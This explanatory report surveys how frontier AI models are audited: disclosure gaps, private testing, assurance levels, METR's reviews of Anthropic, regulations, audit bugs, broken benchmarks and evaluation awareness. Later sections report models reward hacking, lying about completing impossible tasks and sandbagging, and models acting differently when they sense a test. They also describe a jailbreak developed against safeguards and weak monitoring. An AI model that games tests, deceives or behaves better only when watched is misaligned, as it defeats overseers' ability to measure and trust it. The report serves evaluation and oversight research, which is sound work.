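*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of nine topics. Reports did fairly well on what they had tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15). They averaged only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

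Only 7 of the 20 reports stated what resources the evaluators had, such as the level of model access, computing power or time. A reader of a typical report therefore can't tell how long evaluators who found no dangerous ability had searched for one. Three reports gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly about people hired to provide a human baseline. No report stated what would make its results out of date.

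These scores measure how much a report discloses, so a poor test described candidly would score well. They also come from a small sample that is almost two years old.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each record included the minimum needed for a rerun. That minimum was the temperature and the output limit, plus the harness and a few other details for agents. It didn't include the seed or the hardware. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required details. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every record for agent tests lacked the evaluation plan and its limits.

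For 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' records contained none.

The data come from leaderboards, evaluation packages and volunteers, so they may lack a setting that a developer mentioned in a footnote. A missing temperature can also be legitimate, since some APIs don't let anyone set it. The 96.5% figure is probably a better guide to what a reader can easily find than to what developers have published.

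Scores are also rarely checked. In the same study, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the 94 differences may be noise, especially on small tests. Results reported only by the developer were more common on agent tests (15.1%) than on safety tests (0.8%). The lack of outside checks matters more on agent tests because their scores are the most sensitive to the harness.

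### What a developer can publish without spoiling the test

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Public test items can end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. Some material is also dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that works on every request or a transcript of a successful attack.

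Neither reason justifies most of the gaps Reuel and colleagues found. Disclosing a temperature, an output limit or a number of attempts reveals no test items and is of little use to an attacker. A developer can also publish the prompt template with an invented item in place of a real one. For a paired comparison, an auditor needs only a list of item numbers and grades, with a label for items that share a passage or a source, so the text of the questions can stay secret.

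Regrading is harder to allow because the auditor has to see the full answers, which often reveal the questions. The developer can show the full answers to a few vetted auditors and publish a sample for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, receive the full audit report, while the public gets a redacted version.

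### Running a private test on a private model

Sometimes the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test items, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. An ordinary API keeps the weights private but exposes the test items, because every question passes through the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the developer can't watch or influence the test, so that it can't train a model to pass.

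One way to build such an environment is with a secure enclave, another name for the trusted execution environment that can prove which software it is running. In outline, the test works like this:

1. The developer and the auditor inspect the test program and agree on what it may output.
2. The program starts inside the enclave, and the processor signs a record of exactly which software is running.
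3. Both sides check that record. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted items, which only the enclave can decrypt.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the test ran on secure enclaves in Nvidia H100 processors and protected both sides, but it used only small systems not in commercial use.

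When an auditor reruns an evaluation under different settings, the terms of the agreement matter as much as the encryption. If only a total score leaves the enclave, the auditor can't compare models item by item or find out why a score changed. If each new temperature needs separate approval, testing 12 configurations could take months. The two sides should approve a program that accepts a list of configurations and sends item-level results only to the auditor. They also need to compare the weights in the enclave with those that customers use, because the enclave can prove which weights it ran but not that customers get the same ones.

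Simpler arrangements mainly protect the developer's secrets. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on laptops it monitors. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality it uses to protect information. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

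| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with reasoning, token scores and a switch for safety filters | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of test logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, training data and records, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
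| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and surprise inspections, designed to expose deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal's lists of methods show where reruns fit, although it does not discuss them as a separate method. At level 1, auditors run their own private tests, so they can show that a safety score drops when the prompt changes. But they largely rely on the company's account of how it ran its own tests.

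Auditors start reproducing the developer's tests at level 2, where they repeat a sample to confirm that the company ran them as described. This can expose a company that reported only its most favourable results. An exact repeat may not expose a claim that holds only under the developer's settings, so auditors at level 2 should also vary those settings. Brundage and colleagues support this in principle, since they want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria.

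At level 3, auditors monitor the models continuously, and a certificate lapses when the system changes materially. Automatically rerunning evaluations after each change would suit this level well. Level 4 adds evidence that the company has not swapped the model or hidden another one. Rerunning evaluations, under any settings, cannot reveal a more dangerous model that the company never submitted.

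Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level then in practice and recommended it as the minimum for all leading AI systems. They thought level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026 and recommended it for the most advanced companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if investment started soon.

### What OpenAI gives evaluators

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI says it gives outside evaluators specific guidance on drawing out a model's strongest performance. It also provides reasoning traces and other intermediate records where evaluators need them to assess deception, sandbagging or awareness of being tested. METR and Apollo Research have used these records in their evaluations since GPT-5.

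OpenAI also asks anyone evaluating its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, because users are likely to rely on it. This makes sense when testing what an OpenAI model can do, but in a comparison, the rival model would need a harness that suits it equally well.

The playbook recommends that reports describe the claim, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as cheating. If developers did the same for every score they publish, they would fill many gaps in the *Evaluation Cards* data. But the playbook does not commit OpenAI to giving evaluators its test items, grading code or item-level results, and it sets no minimum time before release. This package is more useful for running a new test than for rerunning one of OpenAI's.

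### Three METR reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. One of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR the internal version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

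The reviewers changed part of this judgement after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. They then thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review relied solely on the internal report, without rerunning anything, and Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight. The review is good evidence that seeing more documents is valuable, but it doesn't show what a rerun would have found. To test the monitoring directly, an auditor could plant known examples of misbehaviour in the logs and count how many the monitor caught at different alarm thresholds.

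An earlier review by METR (2026) shows what testing can add. In May, METR assessed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about internal use of its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

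METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own evaluations.

The third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November and drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.

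The terms of publication also differed. For the October review, Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication, though it did neither. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it.

### The rules in December 2026

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

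- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has run any tests. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so auditors may start work without knowing which standards the company has promised to meet.

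California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. These laws can improve disclosure, but they don't require a developer to let an outsider test anything. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the two state laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social effects such as addiction to AI.

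Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can in some circumstances evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can request access through an API or to the source code. This is the strongest legal basis for a rerun in any of these rules, but only the Commission can use it. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice commit to bringing in independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. The exceptions include models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and cases where the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

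An auditor who wants to rerun a test under different settings needs to know who chooses the settings and who can publish the results:

| Rule or agreement | May the auditor choose the settings? | May the auditor publish? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The listed commitments don't specify | The listed commitments don't specify |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Only if a contract allows it | Only if a contract allows it |
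| EU AI Act | Yes, for the Commission and its experts | Within the Act's confidentiality rules |
| EU code of practice | Depends on the agreement with the company | Yes, within confidentiality agreements |
| Anthropic's October agreement with METR | No common standard exists | Yes, but Anthropic can require some redactions |

There are also few rules on what an audit report must contain. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only 2 called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources, and 8 called for details such as how the auditors were selected and paid. Of the six jurisdictions they covered, only the EU called for either kind of disclosure. They scored the AI Act together with a draft of the code, so the EU's result partly reflects voluntary commitments.

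### Independence, payment and review of drafts

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are accurate, and METR's freedom in practice will depend on how often Anthropic requires redactions.

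When Anthropic first proposed the idea, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

METR's record counters part of this criticism. METR published harsh assessments of Anthropic's evidence in May and October, the second while Anthropic held a veto. But in both, it agreed with the company's main conclusion that the risk was low, so these reviews don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

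Paying auditors creates a separate problem, because an auditor who wants the next contract may go easy on the client. Companies will probably pay for most audits, as they do for financial audits, since few nonprofits could fund many at $1 million each. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Even an unpaid auditor can fear losing access.

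Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has hired Accenture to do embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and it acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture is too big to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI looking safe.

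Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At their third level, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

Developers usually want to read a draft before publication. This lets them correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker, but it also gives them a chance to press for softer conclusions. In May METR addressed this by publishing both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, instead opens with a statement on whether redacted information was important to its conclusions.

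Independence matters most when readers cannot check the auditor's judgement, as with a review of confidential documents. With a rerun, a second auditor who has the same code and access can repeat the work and catch a biased choice of settings. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Auditors can avoid most of these negotiations when a model's weights are open. METR lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. An auditor who downloads the weights has a fixed version of the model, full control of decoding and as many queries as the hardware allows, and needs nobody's approval to publish. The auditor still doesn't get the developer's original test code or access to the model before release.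 For closed models, Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours, which would protect people who test in good faith and follow established practices.

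## How a sensitivity analysis can itself mislead

Rerunning a test under different settings requires new code to alter the prompts and compare the scores, and a bug in that code can produce a believable result that has nothing to do with the model. In *Auditing the Audit*, published in July 2026, Li and colleagues recorded the bugs in their own audit of five safety tests. They used 200 items from each test and two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They also wrote *SafetyRepro*, the study of ranking reversals, which used the same five tests.

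They altered every item in three ways. A format change affected only the layout, a semantic change reworded the item, and an attribute change altered its substance, for example by turning a hateful statement into a harmless one. They then compared the effects:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{attribute}}|}{\max(|\Delta_{\text{format}}|, |\Delta_{\text{semantic}}|, 0.01)}$$

Each $|\Delta|$ is the average size of the change in score. A ratio above 1 means the score changed more when the substance changed than when the wording or layout did.

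### Five types of failure

Some changes never reached the model because the program stored the new style for the option labels but the code that built the prompt ignored it. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, every format change had no effect on the prompt, so a reader would have concluded that the models were insensitive to format. Li and colleagues had already fixed this bug in one file, but the fix did not cover the scoring code, which built its prompts in another file.

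Answer extraction caused another failure. The grading program could extract answers from only 44% of Qwen's responses to TruthfulQA, and it marked the rest wrong. Format changes altered how many answers it could extract, so the grader caused part of the measured sensitivity.

The scoring also departed from the tests' own rules in three places:

- On CrowS-Pairs, the program treated the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. Mistral's score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype.
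- On TruthfulQA, the correct options always came first, and Qwen scored 100% in an early run.
- On ToxiGen, the program looked for the two possible verdicts among the 50 most probable next tokens. Usually neither was there, so it fell back on the more common answer, and format appeared to have exactly no effect. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while repairing an earlier one.

A fourth type of failure affected the error bars. The program resampled the original items and their altered versions separately, which discarded the pairing between them. For a Llama model later dropped from the study, this gave a ratio of about 9.5 with a confidence interval 26 wide. This is the weakest of the demonstrations because there is no like-for-like comparison with the corrected method.

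The last type is a metric that doesn't suit the test. Qwen's score on BBQ did not change when the program swapped the demographic groups in the questions, so its ratio was zero. On most tests a zero would suggest a fault, but on BBQ it could also mean perfect fairness, because a fair model should give the same answer whichever group the question mentions. Qwen scored only 34% on these three-option questions, barely better than guessing, so the result is poor evidence for either reading.

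Seven of the ten combinations of model and test got a different verdict once Li and colleagues had repaired the program.

### Six checks and no confirmed result

They propose that a result should count as confirmatory only if it passes six checks:

1. Fewer than 20% of the changes leave the scored prompt identical, and the program can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The score on the original items is clearly better than guessing.
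3. Format or wording changes the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio doesn't divide by almost nothing.
4. The error bars keep each item paired with its altered versions.
5. The report states whether answers on this test should change or stay the same when the attribute changes.
6. After every repair, someone inspects the raw scores and adds an automatic test that would have caught the bug.

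Mistral's result on XSTest shows why the third check is needed. Its ratio was 85, but only because the program divided a change of 0.99 by one of 0.012.

None of the ten results qualified as confirmatory. Three were ineligible because the changes or the ratio did not suit the test, three relied on unvalidated scoring, and two failed a numerical check. The two TruthfulQA results passed every check in force at the time, but Li and colleagues classed them as exploratory.

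No result could have passed, because the last two checks were still only proposals, so the fact that none did is not evidence against the five tests. Two small models and five tests are also too few to show how common such bugs are in other people's audits. *SafetyRepro* has the same authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of every bug, including the wrong number it produced and how much the fix changed that number. The log would let readers judge how carefully an auditor had looked, but it can't include bugs nobody found.

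### When a model runs the audit

Petri is a program in which one model audits another. The auditor model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer environment. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a chosen behaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether the target's score depends on what the auditor model has read.

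In one condition, the auditor could browse a real codebase, which earlier research had found makes scenarios more realistic. In another, it could read transcripts of the target model taking a related benchmark. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, each from about 20 runs.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
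| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With Grok as the auditor, the codebase sharply reduced the measured reward hacking. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were already near the minimum, so they could not fall much further. Transcripts raised the score in all four pairs.

These differences are too large to be noise, but their cause is less clear. The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The auditor probably learned how to tempt a model into cheating, and little about this particular target. When Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer had an effect. The codebase still lowered scores in three of the four pairs, but the effect was not significant under the other team's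 yes-or-no grading.

They found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's average sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. The three judge models' scores agreed only moderately, and no humans graded the transcripts.

Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main study. That would show how much the choice of auditor affects the rate, but not which auditor's rate is correct.

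### Choosing settings to sink a claim

Even if the code has no bugs, an auditor can pick settings that undermine a claim, just as a developer can pick settings that support it. In the invented example of models A and B, A led in nine of 12 configurations. A hostile auditor could test only templates 2 and 3 with reasoning, arguing that customers let models reason and never use the developer's template. A would then trail in three of the four configurations tested. The developer could test only template 1, where A leads in all four. Either choice would sound reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the results for the other configurations.

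The usual remedy is to fix the set of configurations in advance, but the plan can still change. Li and colleagues recorded theirs on 19 April 2026 and amended it three days later. They dropped one of their three models and a planned check by human graders, and they found two of the scoring bugs only after recording the plan. They disclosed all this and labelled the later analyses exploratory. A less candid auditor could use a bug as an excuse to discard an unwelcome result, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not protect against gaming.

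A recorded plan also doesn't help if the auditor has already tried the settings in private, which is easy with a public model. The developer and the auditor could each choose half the configurations before either runs them, but only if the developer agrees to take part.

### Averaging away the setting that matters

Suppose a safeguard fails 20% of the time with the one template customers use and never fails with nine templates nobody uses. Its average failure rate over the ten is 2%. A large configuration set can therefore make a model look safer by including many irrelevant settings.

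Averaging over tasks can mislead in the same way. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for covert actions, such as hiding something important from the user. According to OpenAI's system card, the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. It showed no deception on the other covert-action tasks, so an average over all the tasks would have hidden most of the problem.

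Auditors can make a sensitivity analysis less misleading by weighting settings by how people use the model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write the final reply in each. OpenAI warns that usage changes over time and that it can't faithfully reconstruct every context. An outside auditor usually has no such conversations. Weighting by use can also hide a rare but dangerous setting. A setting that accounts for 0.1% of conversations and fails half the time adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the auditor should report the worst setting separately.

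### Stable scores on faulty tests

A score can stay the same under every prompt and temperature because the test itself is faulty. CORE-Bench had grading errors of this kind, and two audits in 2026 found similar faults in software engineering tests.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real software projects. A model's fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working fixes. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the task hadn't described.

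If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. That would have left little room to measure progress, since the best published score was then 80.9%. But OpenAI had looked only at tasks that o3 struggled with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole test.

Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some items. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. This proves that the models had seen those items, but not how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, which is stronger evidence that exposure affected scores.

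OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review backed by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so roughly 10 points or more of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

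Broken tasks can also make a sensitivity analysis misleading. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget hardly raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro. This may be partly because some tasks have tests that reject correct work, which a model can't pass however many tokens it uses.

Safety tests may be faulty more often than other tests. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks. Removing the flagged tasks changed the order of models on public leaderboards.

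The agent makes mistakes too. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. It also fully matched only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of another coding test had found independently. Automated review is therefore useful for choosing which tasks people should check, but not for deleting tasks without a human check.

OpenAI recommends private, expert-written tasks to avoid contamination. These tasks are expensive, and outsiders, who can't see them, have a harder time finding their faults.

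### Rare failures

Repeated sampling can put an upper limit on how often a model fails in the settings tested, but that limit doesn't extend to other settings. Suppose an auditor draws $k$ settings at random from all those in use and would certainly notice a failure in any setting that had one. If none appears, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the share of settings with the failure is below

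$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

If a result holds in all 12 randomly drawn settings, it could still fail in up to 22% of the possible settings, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 settings with no failures. Real audits provide weaker evidence, because auditors rarely draw settings at random and can easily miss a failure.

In September 2026, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI added a similar caution to it, warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

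Skilled attackers can find failures that random sampling would miss. According to OpenAI, experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop their jailbreak for GPT-5.5. An auditor who stopped after five hours might have reported that the safeguards held. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented the institute from verifying the final safeguards.

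Estimates from real conversations help with failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy before counting other safeguards, which leaves about 466 violations per million. Such estimates describe ordinary users, but an attacker may write prompts unlike any in the sample.

### When the format gives the test away

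Models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, changing the format could alter its score by making the test more or less obvious.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and why. In models with under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the stated reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. The share fell to about 60% in models with around 12 billion parameters, which more often recognised a known benchmark or inferred the prompt's purpose. Larger models may therefore recognise a test in any format.

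Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 shows how hard it is to control for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the incentive that the test required also made the model suspicious. GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspicion in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to do badly and in none of the others, and it sometimes identified the test as a sandbagging test.

Apollo later found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's system card gives 22.1% for GPT-5.5 across Apollo's tests, so the two GPT-5.5 rates probably measure different things. Awareness was so common in Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo did not expect its tests to reveal much about the model's alignment, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by Ivanov.

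Findings differ on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which stated awareness made open-weight models look safer than they were. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found little effect. Awareness can also make a model look less safe. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

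The purpose a model attributes to a test may explain some of this. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability than when it described the user as testing its boundaries.

Pooling results from different scenarios can also create a misleading correlation. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it mentioned an alignment test, but differences between the scenarios explained this. An auditor should therefore compare samples with and without such mentions within the same scenario.

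That comparison relies on the model writing down its suspicions. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in apparent tests. When they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the habit was still more common in apparent tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

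With an open-weight model, an auditor can look for signs of awareness in the internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found activations that helped distinguish tests from real conversations in all six models they studied. These signals had almost no correlation with whether a model mentioned being tested. They may not be signs of awareness, because *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that such methods largely detect the layout typical of benchmarks. A detector trained on pairs that vary format and context separately can recover a real signal, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026).

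Singh and Chaudhary also tried to remove the models' awareness of being tested. When they rewrote prompts to look more like real use and adjusted the models' activations, the models changed their answer from "test" to "real use" for 71% of 200 prompts. Rewriting alone changed the answer for 48%. They measured only how the models classified the prompts, not whether the models then behaved more naturally. Auditors also can't adjust the activations of a closed model.

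More realistic scenarios are the main alternative for closed models, but the Petri results show that their scores can be hard to interpret. Reward hacking may have fallen with the codebase because the target behaves better in realistic work, which would make the lower score more accurate. The codebase may instead have made the auditor model less inventive, in which case the lower score understates the problem. An auditor could separate the two explanations by saving one set of scenarios and running each with and without the realistic details, so that the auditor model's inventiveness stays the same.
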